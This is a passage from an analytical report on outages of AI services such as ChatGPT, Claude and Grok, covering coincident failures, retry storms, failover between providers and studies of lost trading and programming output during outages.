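That comparison uses the wrong base rate, however. ChatGPT's record begins in February 2023 and Claude's in July 2023, so the months before July cannot show whether the two services failed together. The base rate has to come from the 418 days that both records cover. ChatGPT's rate over those days was at most 15%, which assumes that all 63 of its outage days fell within them.

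At a base rate of 15%, chance alone would produce 4.4 shared days on average, and seven or more about one time in eight. At 11%, the average would be 3.2, and seven or more would occur roughly one time in thirty. The observed seven are somewhat surprising or not very surprising, depending on the base rate, which Chu and colleagues do not give. Another researcher could calculate it by counting the days in their published data, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024).

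Even then the counts would be so small that, with two or three fewer shared days, there would be no overlap to explain. Incidents at both companies clustered on weekdays and between 8 am and 4 pm Pacific time, which produces some shared days without any common fault. ChatGPT also failed on seven of the 27 days when Anthropic's console had an outage, but Claude had outages on at least six of those days too, so they add almost no new evidence. Some other pairs of services show little or no sign of a link. OpenAI's API had an outage on only three of Claude's 29 outage days, and Character.AI shared none with Claude, although both companies used Google's cloud. The claim of no correlation is too strong, but these data cannot establish a correlation either.

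One of the seven shared days was presumably 4 June 2024. ChatGPT stopped responding at about 7:33 am Pacific time and came back at 10:17. Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed more briefly that morning, while Google's Gemini mostly kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). The article speculates about a larger common problem. People locked out of ChatGPT may instead have moved to its rivals and overloaded them.

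ChatGPT apparently failed first that morning, as one would expect if its users had overwhelmed the smaller services. But Tech Newsday gives no traffic figures and includes no explanation from Anthropic or Perplexity. The overload explanation is plausible, but the two services may have failed for unrelated reasons. Confirming it would require evidence that requests to Claude rose sharply after 7:33 and that errors followed the rise.

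### The outage of 3 September 2026

More than two years later, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that simultaneous outages of all three are unusual. The sequence below comes from the companies' own records, converted to Pacific time.

| Service | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, one model only (Sonnet 5) | 5:37 am | 5:56 am |
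| Claude, several of the larger models | 6:26 am | 9:16 am |
| Grok | 6:30 am | about 10:07 am |
| ChatGPT and Codex, routing error | 7:43 am | fix at 8:17 am |
| ChatGPT and Codex, whole incident | 7:58 am (first logged) | 9:55 am |

OpenAI logged its incident 15 minutes after the routing error began. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had a second period of errors after the fix, which the company resolved without giving a separate cause. OpenAI's notice covered 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login, search, image generation and voice mode. Grok was down longest, for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

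A shared cause is quite plausible for the Claude and Grok failures, since Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI, whose Memphis centre failed that morning. The main Claude failure and the Grok failure began four minutes apart. Only some Claude models failed, which would fit if Anthropic ran only part of its service in Memphis. However, Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, and Sonnet 5 failed briefly almost an hour before Grok did.

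The Memphis failure does not explain ChatGPT's trouble, which came more than an hour later and which OpenAI attributed to a separate cause. Some reports suggested that a supplier shared by all three services had failed. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, a Bulgarian account of the day, reports that Cloudflare flatly denied this. Other reports blamed Microsoft's cloud region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's outage history.

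Shared suppliers can cause joint failures. When Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025, Claude reportedly had trouble along with ChatGPT, the online shopping platform Shopify and the website of New Jersey's public transport system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* records that an error at an unnamed supplier triggered a Claude outage of two and a half hours in October 2025. In both cases, the companies involved acknowledged the outside cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was coincidence or the three shared a dependency that outsiders could not see.

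Users leaving ChatGPT cannot have started the trouble at Claude and Grok, since both had been failing for more than an hour before the routing error. They could have slowed recovery at those two services or put extra load on Gemini, whose users reported slow and failed responses. Any users who moved from Claude or Grok to ChatGPT would probably have added little to its load, because ChatGPT is so much larger than either, and OpenAI did not describe a surge in demand. None of the companies published request counts that would show how many people switched.

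Some of the apparent spread may come from mistaken complaints on Downdetector. The site received about 500 reports about Gemini that morning, but Google posted no official outage notice. Some of these users may have had a real problem, as Google did report a fault with newly created API keys for developers. Others may have heard that AI was down and blamed the wrong company. By contrast, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all confirmed their failures.

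Downdetector's counts are also easy to misread. Notebookcheck gives a peak of over 35,000 reports on ChatGPT in the United States. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) gives more than 43,000 at around 8 pm Indian time, and International Business Times gives more than 340,000 worldwide. The last figure appears to be a total for the whole outage, while the others are readings at its height. Claude peaked at about 1,400 reports and Grok at about 1,200. ChatGPT has far more users, so its higher peak does not mean its failure was 25 times as severe as Claude's. Grok's outage also lasted longer than ChatGPT's.

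Complaints have the advantage of appearing sooner than status page notices. Reports of problems with ChatGPT rose on 3 September before OpenAI had posted anything, as they had on 10 April 2024. A researcher could use Downdetector to find roughly when a failure began and the company's notices to see which products it affected. Neither source shows how many requests went unanswered.

The evidence best fits two separate events. The Memphis failure took down Grok and probably part of Claude, and OpenAI made a routing mistake on the same morning. OpenAI logged nearly an incident a day that summer, so it would have been unsurprising for one to occur during a long outage elsewhere. The day was unusual because OpenAI's incident was a big one.

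### When only part of a service stops

Many outages leave some way to reach a model. On 18 September 2025 a fault raised error rates on every Claude model except Sonnet 4.0, so customers who could switch to that model may not have needed another company. Sonnet 3.5 was the last to recover. The main Claude failure of 3 September 2026 mostly affected Anthropic's most advanced models. People who lost access to one of those might still have been able to use a weaker Claude model.

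A partial stop can also look random to users. Overnight on 2 September 2025, ChatGPT's web page sometimes came up blank because misconfigured protection against malicious traffic was blocking some of the page's own code. OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show a response. Many people got their answer by refreshing the page, so the model had evidently kept running, and whether users lost access depended partly on whether they tried again.

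Login failures vary in how much access they block. In the Claude incident of 29 September 2026, people who were already signed in could mostly continue their conversations. The failure on 28 April was broader. Anthropic reported that people could not reach the Claude website or log in to Claude Code, and that the API was rejecting requests because of authentication errors. Developers with valid API keys had no dependable way around the failure, because the system has to check the key on each request. The outage also affected Claude for Government, a version for public agencies. Anthropic did not report whether sessions that were already open survived, and we can't infer from the September incident that they did.

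The models may well have been running normally throughout those 78 minutes. If so, a fault in the identity check had nearly the same effect on Anthropic's customers as switching the models off, while every copy stayed loaded and ready. Anybody who could still get past the check, or who had another route to the same servers, could have used the models.

The most important of these other routes are the copies of Claude hosted by cloud providers. A company that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI logs in through Amazon or Google, so a login failure at Anthropic would not necessarily affect it. But Anthropic's notice for 28 April lists only the company's own website, API and tools, so it is unclear from the notice whether the cloud copies kept working.

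The best indirect evidence comes from the faulty routing of August 2025, which affected a far larger share of requests on Anthropic's own API than on Bedrock or Vertex AI. The fault made answers worse without stopping them, but it shows that a problem in Anthropic's own service can leave copies of the model on other platforms largely unaffected. A fault in the model's own software might affect every copy if the cloud companies had installed the same version. For an outage like that of 28 April, one could tell from Amazon's and Google's request logs whether Claude had stopped running or had only become unreachable through Anthropic's own service.

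## What breaks in products and workflows when a model stops

During an outage, a company that builds on someone else's model sees a run of failed requests. What its customers notice depends on how its software handles those failures. Most of the public evidence comes from coding tools and customer-support products, because the companies that sell them publish incident reports.

### One failed request

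Suppose a shopper asks a shop's support chatbot where a parcel is. The chatbot's software adds instructions and the order record to the question and sends it all to the model's API. Normally the API returns an answer with the code 200, for success, but if something has failed, it may return an error code instead. Code 500 means an unspecified fault on the provider's side, 529 is Anthropic's code for an overloaded service, and 401 means the identity check failed. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported 401 errors on 6 April 2026, during a login fault that lasted about two hours, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude was down*.

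Sometimes a request gets no response, and the software stops waiting after a set time, called a timeout. A timeout doesn't show whether the model has stopped or is only slow, and the provider's servers may still be working on an answer that nobody will read.

When a model stops, the software that calls it can try again, queue the request for later, send it to another model or show the user an error. A queue works for a nightly summary of complaints, but not for a person waiting in a chat window.

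These responses begin only if the software detects a fault. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that during Anthropic's quality problems of August and September 2025, the API kept returning the success code, so its customers' automatic checks passed while their users got worse answers.

The provider's status page is a poor trigger for switching models, because notices can come very late. On 10 February 2026, users began reporting failures in Claude at 19:33 UTC, but Anthropic posted its first notice two hours and 38 minutes later. By then the last big wave of complaints had passed, according to StatusGator's *Claude outage* (2026). StatusGator sells early warnings of outages, so it has an interest in publicising such delays. Still, a product that waited for the notice would have missed most of the period when switching could help.

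### Retry storms

Retrying a failed request is usually sensible. Anthropic reported that about 10% of requests to its Claude Opus 4.8 model failed for nearly two hours on 16 June 2026. At that error rate, a product that retries up to three times would lose only one request in 10,000, if attempts fail independently. GitHub (2026) declared Opus 4.8 available again in its coding assistant, Copilot, more than an hour before Anthropic's errors ended. Retries may be part of the reason, though GitHub does not mention them.

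Retries do harm when most attempts fail. If a product sends 1,000 requests a second and immediately retries each failed request up to three times, the provider receives 4,000 requests a second when every attempt fails. If another program between the product and the provider also makes three retries for each attempt it receives, the total is 16,000.

A partial failure can be nearly as bad. Suppose the provider can still answer 600 requests a second, and let p be the chance that an attempt fails. A request goes unanswered only if all four attempts fail, which has probability p⁴. The load settles where

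1,000 × (1 − p⁴) = 600

which gives p ≈ 0.80. The number of attempts is then 1,000 × (1 + p + p² + p³), or about 2,900 a second. The provider has lost 40% of the capacity it needs and receives almost three times its normal traffic. This calculation assumes that rejecting a request takes no effort. In practice it takes some, so the provider will probably answer fewer than 600. Engineers call this a retry storm.

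The usual remedy is to wait longer before each new attempt, which engineers call exponential backoff. The table compares immediate retries with waits of two, four and eight seconds when the provider fails completely for ten seconds.

| | Immediate retries | Waits of 2, 4 and 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts during the failure | 40,000 | 22,000 |
| Requests from that period that eventually succeed | almost none | all 10,000 |

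If clients wait between retries, each request makes at least one attempt after the provider has recovered. But the delayed requests arrive on top of new ones, so the provider receives 3,000 requests a second for the first two seconds and 2,000 a second for the next six. If it can't handle that load, the restart may fail. Adding a random amount of time to each wait spreads the retries out.

Waiting between retries helps a product like this much less in a long outage. After 14 seconds, the third retries of the earliest requests arrive alongside the first attempts of new ones, and the load returns to 4,000 requests a second. The product then needs a circuit breaker, a rule that blocks nearly all requests after many failures but lets an occasional one through as a test. Longer waits help more with programs that retry until they succeed. A thousand such programs send 1,000 requests a second when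 each tries once a second, but only about 17 once their waits have grown to a minute.

Retries helped prolong ChatGPT's outage of 3 February 2026. During a Claude outage that June, the notice *Claude is in a major outage* (2026) advised developers to lengthen the waits between retries.

### Coding tools that stopped

Claude Code depends on Claude, and OpenAI's Codex depends on OpenAI's models. If its models become unreachable, either tool can still open but can't do its main job.

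Claude Code stopped in this way on 3 February 2026, the same day as ChatGPT's login trouble. Developers got 500 errors, and requests to all Claude models failed more often than usual. Anthropic applied a fix within about 20 minutes, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Claude code down outage anthropic* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge. User complaints began 16 minutes before the official notice, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rate on API across all Claude models* (2026), so users had been without the tool for somewhat longer. The fault returned less than two hours after Anthropic had declared it over, but it lasted four minutes and caused fewer failed requests, according to another IsDown record.

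Three weeks later, on 24 February, complaints about Claude peaked at more than 4,700. Yuchen Jin, a startup founder, joked on X that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%. NDTV ran the story under the headline *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, although the article itself calls the remark a joke. Nobody had measured the drop, and researchers who estimate lost output use quite different evidence.

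The time of day makes the number even less believable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) describes errors in a single model. Staff posted the first notice at 4:22 am in California, and errors were back to normal levels by 5:10 am, when few Silicon Valley programmers would have been at work. Late the next morning, California time, Anthropic recorded a failure of Opus 4.6 that affected more products but ended in about 20 minutes.

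Jin also wrote that he had not typed a line of code in two months. This is one person's remark, but it suggests one way dependence could grow. A programmer who now only describes what the code should do may be slow to start writing it by hand during an outage, even if they still know how.

The failure of 23 June was wider. Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) lists the Claude website, the developer console, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork as affected, and rates the incident critical. According to a later copy of the notices in IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026), staff announced a fix 34 minutes after their first notice, but errors continued for another 40 minutes and lasted 85 minutes in total. Anthropic had already suspended Claude Fable 5, so customers who had switched to another Claude model now lost at least some access to that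 one too. Anthropic had not published a cause when The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) appeared that day.

On 1 December, Codex users could not start or resume threads, the saved conversations in which Codex works on a task. Complaints on Downdetector peaked at about 1,500, and OpenAI soon restored the service, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down*. People who could not resume a thread lost access to the record of their work as well as to the model, so switching to a rival's tool would have replaced only the model.

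### Products that keep running with less

GitHub Copilot offers models from several developers, so it can keep working when one model fails. On 29 July 2026, Anthropic had problems across its Claude models. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that up to 21% of Copilot's requests to Fable 5 failed, but the average failure rate across all Copilot requests was 0.006%.

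Cursor, which also offers models from several companies, rated its own incident that day critical and kept it open for three hours and 17 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors affecting Anthropic models* (2026). Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* records that Anthropic's errors ended at 21:26 UTC, nearly two hours before Cursor closed its incident. Cursor did not publish a failure rate, and its users could presumably have switched to another company's model, so the outage may have affected the two companies more similarly than their reports suggest.

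Offering many models doesn't help if they all come from the same company. Pingoru's *GitHub incident* (2026) shows that seven OpenAI models became less available in Copilot at once during OpenAI's outage of 25 July, and that GitHub told users to choose another model or let Copilot pick one through its "Auto" setting.

By June 2026, GitHub had stopped counting the loss of one model as an incident in Copilot itself and started listing it under a separate heading for model providers. GitHub explains that users of many Copilot features can switch to another model. That reasoning is fair, but readers can no longer tell from Copilot's published availability when programmers lost a particular model.

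In other products, the model supplies a feature that the rest of the software can work without. When one of StackGuardian's AI suppliers failed on 16 June 2026, the code generation, compliance assistance and AI agents in its cloud management software returned errors or incomplete results. The tools that set up customers' machines and enforce their rules kept working, according to StackGuardian's *Degraded AI Features Due to AI Provider Service Disruption* (2026).

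The loss is more serious when the feature does work that staff would otherwise do. During OpenAI's outage of June 2025, Kustomer, a customer-support company, warned of errors in its AI agents, its summaries and the tools that help human agents reply. IsDown's *Reported Third Party Event* (2025) lists the incident as lasting about nine hours. If an AI agent normally answers most questions, a shop may not have enough people on duty to take over, and those people must also work without the summaries.

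Zendesk, a larger company in the same business, used a planned fallback when some of its AI agents failed in February 2025. The failed agents included those in the chat window where Zendesk's own customers ask for help. The company replaced the window with an ordinary web form until the agents worked again (Zendesk, 2025). Customers could still ask for help, though they presumably waited longer for an answer.

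### A different model without notice

A product can also hide a failure by sending requests to another model. In November 2025, paying subscribers of the AI search service Perplexity complained that they had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 but were getting answers from cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. They said the page still showed Sonnet 4.5 as the model, according to remio, whose account is hostile to Perplexity.

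Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, blamed an engineering bug and denied that the company had intentionally substituted cheaper models. According to a second article by remio, he also said Perplexity sometimes uses fallback models when the chosen model is in very high demand or returns an error. He may well be right, but some users apparently had no way to know which model had answered them.

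Most outage records will show a person who gets an answer from a substitute model as unaffected. If the substitute is worse, the outage causes mistakes or extra checking rather than missing answers. To notice this, a researcher would have to know which model produced each answer.

### Work left half done

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running tests. A failure halfway through can do more damage than one at the start. If an agent has to rename a function in 20 files and stops after 12, the program it was editing may no longer run.

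Writing about the outages of 3 September 2026, Tauschek (2026) points out in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that a failed chat message usually loses one reply, whereas a failed agent request may involve minutes of work and several changes to other systems. That day, Cursor warned its users of errors and "failed Agent turns" with five Claude models, in an incident that lasted two hours and 14 minutes (Pingoru, *Cursor incident*, 2026). Cursor did not report how much work its users lost.

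Restarting a job from the beginning is safe only if its steps are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but an agent that issues a refund and loses its connection to the model before recording it may pay the customer again after a restart. During the June failure, *Claude is in a major outage* therefore advised developers to pause long-running jobs they could not safely repeat. Tauschek recommends checkpoints, saved records of completed steps that let a job resume where it stopped.

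Some damage outlasts the outage. According to IsDown's summary of the June failure, some users lost the context of their chats. OpenAI said that after the 3 September failure, some people who controlled Codex from a phone had to pair the device again.

A deliberate halt without warning would also interrupt agents in the middle of their tasks. Unlike engineers facing a sudden fault, an operator could refuse new tasks and give running ones a few minutes to finish. That would spare customers some of the damage, but it would keep the model running longer, which may be unacceptable if the agents are the reason for the halt.

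### Failover and its limits

Failover means automatically redirecting requests to another provider or model. A company usually does this through a gateway, a program that receives all its requests to models and routes each one. The gateway monitors errors and slow responses, and switches to another provider or model when they pass a set limit.

The easiest failover keeps the same model and changes the company that runs it. On 18 June 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet in Copilot failed because of a fault at one provider. GitHub moved the requests from that provider's endpoints to other partners that offered the same models (GitHub, 2025). Users' prompts should have worked as before, since the model had not changed.

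A similar case six days earlier shows how the number of hosts matters. During Google Cloud's worldwide outage on 12 June, Google's Gemini models became unavailable in Copilot, while Claude models only became less available, according to GitHub (2025). GitHub did not name the provider at fault. Most likely, Copilot got Gemini only from Google, but got Claude from Google and at least one other company.

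Switching to a different model is harder. Mykola Kondratiuk uses models to break software specifications into tasks. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, he ran his most important workflow on another company's model for the first time. He writes in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* that his short prompt produced vague, unstructured text because his usual model had learned to fill in details he had never written down. He needed about 20 minutes to spell out the format and the rules.

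He also found a fault that was easier to miss. One step relied on the model to call a program that fetched current data. The second model used a different format for such calls, so the program didn't run, and the model produced a plausible answer from old data without any error message. This was one person's test of one workflow, but the difference in formats is a general problem, and someone switching in a hurry would be less likely to check for it.

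Other things cannot be moved to another provider on short notice. Conversations saved on a provider's servers may be unreachable during an outage, as the Codex users found in December. Some companies use a fine-tuned model, which a provider has trained further on the company's own examples. The provider normally keeps that model's weights. The company can have a rival train a different model on the same examples, but this takes time and may not give the same results.

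To be ready, a company needs an account, valid credentials and enough reserved capacity at the second provider, and it has to keep paying for any of these that aren't free. Tauschek advises testing the backup on real prompts and calls to other programs, and checking its safety rules, speed and where it stores data. The two providers must also not depend on the same cloud or network supplier. If many customers switch automatically at once, they may overload the provider they switch to, which is one possible explanation for the reports of trouble at Gemini on 3 September.

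Individuals can work around an outage more easily than companies can. Someone locked out of ChatGPT can paste the same question into Claude. Dev Nag, who runs a company that sells AI for customer service, told Manraj that many users permanently added a backup chatbot during the June 2025 outage. He cited a rise in searches for rival tools, which shows interest in switching but not how many people switched or kept using the new tool.

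Zendesk's reports show how slow a company's progress on failover can be. OpenAI's December 2024 outage disrupted Zendesk's AI features for nearly seven hours, and in *Service Incident December 12 2024* (2024) the company promised to develop fallback strategies. When OpenAI failed again in June 2025, Zendesk's engineers did not intervene. The company listed no improvements to make, on the grounds that it had not caused the problem (Zendesk, 2025).

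A year later, a fault in OpenAI's service in Europe disrupted Zendesk's AI agents for 42 minutes. By then Zendesk had a fallback setting for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, but it still had to confirm that the setting was configured properly. It also planned to explore automatic failover and find out why nobody had phoned the on-call engineers, according to its *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026).

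Good figures on how many firms have a working second provider are hard to find. Kondratiuk thinks almost nobody has rehearsed a switch, but this is his impression. He also cites an IBM finding that 88% of enterprises lack a complete inventory of the AI they run. A firm without an inventory will struggle to switch everything over, even if it has a good backup for its main product.

The incident reports suggest that failover was still incomplete in 2026, even at companies that sell AI products. In February, 6% of Copilot's requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. GitHub's software notified affected users about other models, but the company was still working on automatic switching, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026). StackGuardian was building failover between providers in June. These examples probably make the industry look worse prepared than it is, because companies with working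 failover have less reason to publish incident reports.

### Stopping a model and stopping the work

Failover makes stopping one model less damaging. If Copilot can switch its users to another model within seconds, a government or developer that halts Claude will do much less harm to programmers, and will probably face less pressure to reverse the decision, provided the substitute is good enough and the halt does not cover it as well.

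Failover also keeps the work going when a model is halted. This is welcome if the danger lies in that one model, for instance because it has a hidden flaw that others lack. But if the danger lies in what people or agents are doing with the model, failover defeats the purpose of the halt. An agent searching for ways into other companies' computers could carry on with a different model, perhaps a little less effectively.

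Failover between hosts is a more direct obstacle to a halt, because it can keep the halted model itself in use. If Anthropic closed only its own API, a gateway like GitHub's might treat the closure as an ordinary fault and send the requests to a copy of the model on a cloud platform. To prevent that, every host has to stop serving the model, or the gateway's owner has to remove it from the gateway.

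The gateway's owner can do that for many users at once. On 17 June 2026, an invalid configuration change at GitHub made most of Copilot's frontier chat models unavailable in every region for a little over an hour. Some vanished from the menu and others returned an error when selected, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). GitHub restored them by reversing the change. The models had not failed, so anyone with another route to them could have kept using them. Copilot's customers could still use the unaffected models.

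## Measured effects of losing access to an AI model

Incident reports list the products that failed in an outage, but they don't show how much less work people did. To estimate that, researchers need a record of activity that is kept whether or not the model is running. Stock markets log the time of every trade, and GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, publishes the changes they make to public projects. Most studies of lost access therefore concern investors or programmers.

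### Comparing an outage with an ordinary day

Suppose ChatGPT fails from 1:00 to 1:10 one afternoon. To find out whether investors traded less, a researcher should compare trading in a company's stock during the outage with trading in the same stock during the same ten minutes on the previous five trading days. The rest of that day is a poor comparison because trading is usually slow around lunchtime and busy just before the market closes. The figures below are invented.

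| Five minutes from | Trades on ordinary days (average) | Trades during the outage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 1:05 pm | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Average | 65 | 61 | −4 |

Trading fell by 4/65, or about 6%. If the researcher had used the last ten minutes before the close instead, when investors might trade the same stock 120 times in five minutes, the outage would have seemed to halve trading.

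Real studies cover thousands of stocks and several outages, so researchers make all the comparisons at once with a regression. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, uses one of this form:

Trading = α + β × Outage + γ × Controls + Stock + Slot + error

Each observation is one stock in one five-minute interval. *Outage* is 1 if ChatGPT was down during that interval and 0 if it was working. *Stock* is a separate baseline for each company, so that heavily traded stocks don't distort the result. *Slot* is a separate baseline for each time of day around each outage, which accounts for regular lulls such as lunchtime. *Controls* are other factors that affect trading, such as the stock's recent returns and the number of analysts who follow it, and γ measures their influence. α is a constant, and the error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. β, the main estimate, is the average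 difference between an outage interval and an ordinary one when everything else is equal. In the example, β is −4.

β measures the effect of losing ChatGPT only if nothing else about the outage day changed trading. Outages cluster in working hours, but the comparison with the same time on other days takes care of that. It doesn't help if heavy demand caused the outage. On a day of big financial news, for example, investors would also be trading more than usual, so the researcher would see a smaller fall than the outage really caused. The opposite error would arise if engineers saved risky changes for quiet days.

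β also averages over everybody, including people who never use ChatGPT. If the people behind one trade in ten rely on it and do half as much without it, total trading falls by only 5%. A small average effect can therefore hide a large one among users, and a large average effect is believable only if many people were using the model.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

The first study of this kind to attract wide attention was *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025). They identified eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of roughly two hours. Trading volume fell significantly during them.

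The size of the fall in trading volume is less clear. Singapore Management University, where the three did the research, has published two articles about it with different figures. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume in *Generative AI and the stock market*, while Lee puts it at roughly 6% in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Neither article explains the difference.

Trading fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for companies whose shares were held by more "transient" institutions, professional investors that buy and sell quickly. Chong adds that trading dropped only about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed. Cheng and his co-authors infer that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The larger effect around company news supports this. The delay also means that the 18-minute outage can hardly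 have contributed to the result.

Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) and return variance (how much the price fluctuates) fell along with trading volume. Cheng and colleagues take both as signs that fewer well-informed investors were trading. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) also reported a narrower gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. This fits the same explanation, because dealers widen that gap when they fear trading against someone who knows more than they do.

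The outages came on different days and at different hours, and the researchers searched the news to make sure that no other services had failed at the same time. These checks are sensible, but eight outages is a very small sample, however many stocks the data cover, because market-wide conditions affect all the stocks on a given afternoon. If trading on one of the eight afternoons were 40% quieter than usual for an unrelated reason, the average across the eight would fall by 5% even if the outages had no effect.

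The 10% figure is also surprisingly large, given that ChatGPT was less than nine months old throughout the period. For total volume to fall by a tenth, the investors behind a tenth of all US trading would have had to stop completely, or those behind a fifth would have had to trade half as much. This is hard to believe, since computers do much of that trading automatically. Chong mentions earlier research in which a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers lowered trading by 3 to 7% on its first full day. If the 10% figure is right, losing a new chatbot reduced trading more than that power cut did. The 6% figure is somewhat easier to accept.

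Xiaoxue He studied more outages but a narrower group of investors. The sample covers 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, lasting between 16 minutes and six and a half hours, and includes only retail trades, which are made by private individuals. Market data don't label these trades, but many can be identified because they take place off the exchanges, at a price a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote.

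On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 pm New York time and was still down when the market closed at 4 pm, a span of 40 five-minute intervals. The comparison group was the same intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. It excluded 15 March because ChatGPT had also failed that day.

Across 1.56 million observations on 2,340 stocks, retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. The number of trades was 6.3% lower, or about four fewer than the usual 65 in five minutes. Excluding stocks with company news, days of major economic announcements or outages shorter than half an hour barely changed the results. OpenAI's incident reports gave a cause for 11 of the 21 outages. These causes, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data centre, had no plausible connection to the stock market. The estimates are imprecise. The published test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals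 of about 1 to 10% for the fall in volume and 1 to 11% for the fall in trades.

The placebo test is the weakest of the checks. It repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, when ChatGPT was presumably working and the effect should disappear. The test gave t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Researchers usually want a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction. The paper concludes that the effect is unique to actual outages. But if the placebo estimates are about as precise as the real ones, they are 60 to 70% as large. Part of the fall may then come from runs of quiet days that began before ChatGPT failed. A stronger test would repeat the analysis on hundreds of randomly chosen days and count how often it produces a fall of this size.

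Trading fell in both studies, and their estimates are compatible. One would expect a somewhat smaller fall among private investors, since Cheng and his co-authors found a bigger effect among professionals. However, the second study doesn't independently confirm the first. Its period includes all of the first study's, so the two samples probably share most of the 2023 outages, along with anything else unusual about those afternoons.

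Cheng and colleagues and Xiaoxue He both found that price impact fell during ChatGPT outages, but they interpret the fall differently. Xiaoxue He, who found that price impact fell by 15% and volatility by about 9%, argues that ChatGPT gives many private investors similar answers and they overreact together, so the market is calmer without it. Cheng and colleagues find that trading with ChatGPT's help makes stock prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* supports their view with evidence that prices absorbed new information more slowly during ChatGPT outages.

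This dispute matters for measuring dependence because a fall in trading shows that people were using ChatGPT, but not that they were worse off without it. The outage may have saved some people from a bad trade, and others may have lost very little because they made the same trade an hour later, once service returned.

Investors may also have switched to another model. Xiaoxue He points out that this would make the true effect of losing all AI help larger than the estimate. Cheng Qiang told Lee that big financial institutions now use several models, so fears that one outage could shut down the market are unwarranted. Cheng Qiang is probably right about today, but ChatGPT had few good rivals in 2023, which may be why his own study found the largest effect among professionals.

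A newer design could separate the two cases. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes how Lu, Xu and Vulicevic sorted outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025 by whether one provider or several failed. If investors switch freely between models, losing one should matter much less than losing several at once.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

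On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. The model kept running elsewhere. Researchers can study four weeks without ChatGPT, instead of the few hours of an outage, and use nearby countries as a comparison group. They subtract the change in activity in those countries from the change in Italy over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If output fell by 8% in Italy and 3% in France, they would attribute five percentage points of the fall to the block.

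Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied this method to more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday through Thursday of the week before the block with the same days of the week after it. For each day, they recorded whether a user did anything productive, such as submitting code, and whether the user closed an "issue" (a reported bug or a request). They also measured how often project owners accepted the changes a user proposed. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

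| Outcome | All users | Less experienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something productive that day | +0.62 | +1.93* | −0.79 |
| Closed an issue that day | −0.45* | −0.17 | −0.77* |
| Acceptance rate of proposed changes | +0.45 | +1.18* | −0.34 |

The overall change of 0.62 percentage points is small, since 23% of users did something productive on a typical day. It may well be due to chance, as its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. The fall in closed issues is large by comparison, since only 1.4% of users closed an issue on a typical day.

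Less experienced programmers did more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it. The improvement peaked two days after the block and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and that beginners could not spot the errors. They also consider that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. Their measure of experience is crude because they class anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, including veteran programmers who joined late.

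An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block. That version covered about 8,000 users. The 2024 version, which covers more than four times as many, finds no overall fall and supersedes the 50% estimate. The change is also a reason to be cautious about other estimates based on a few days of GitHub data.

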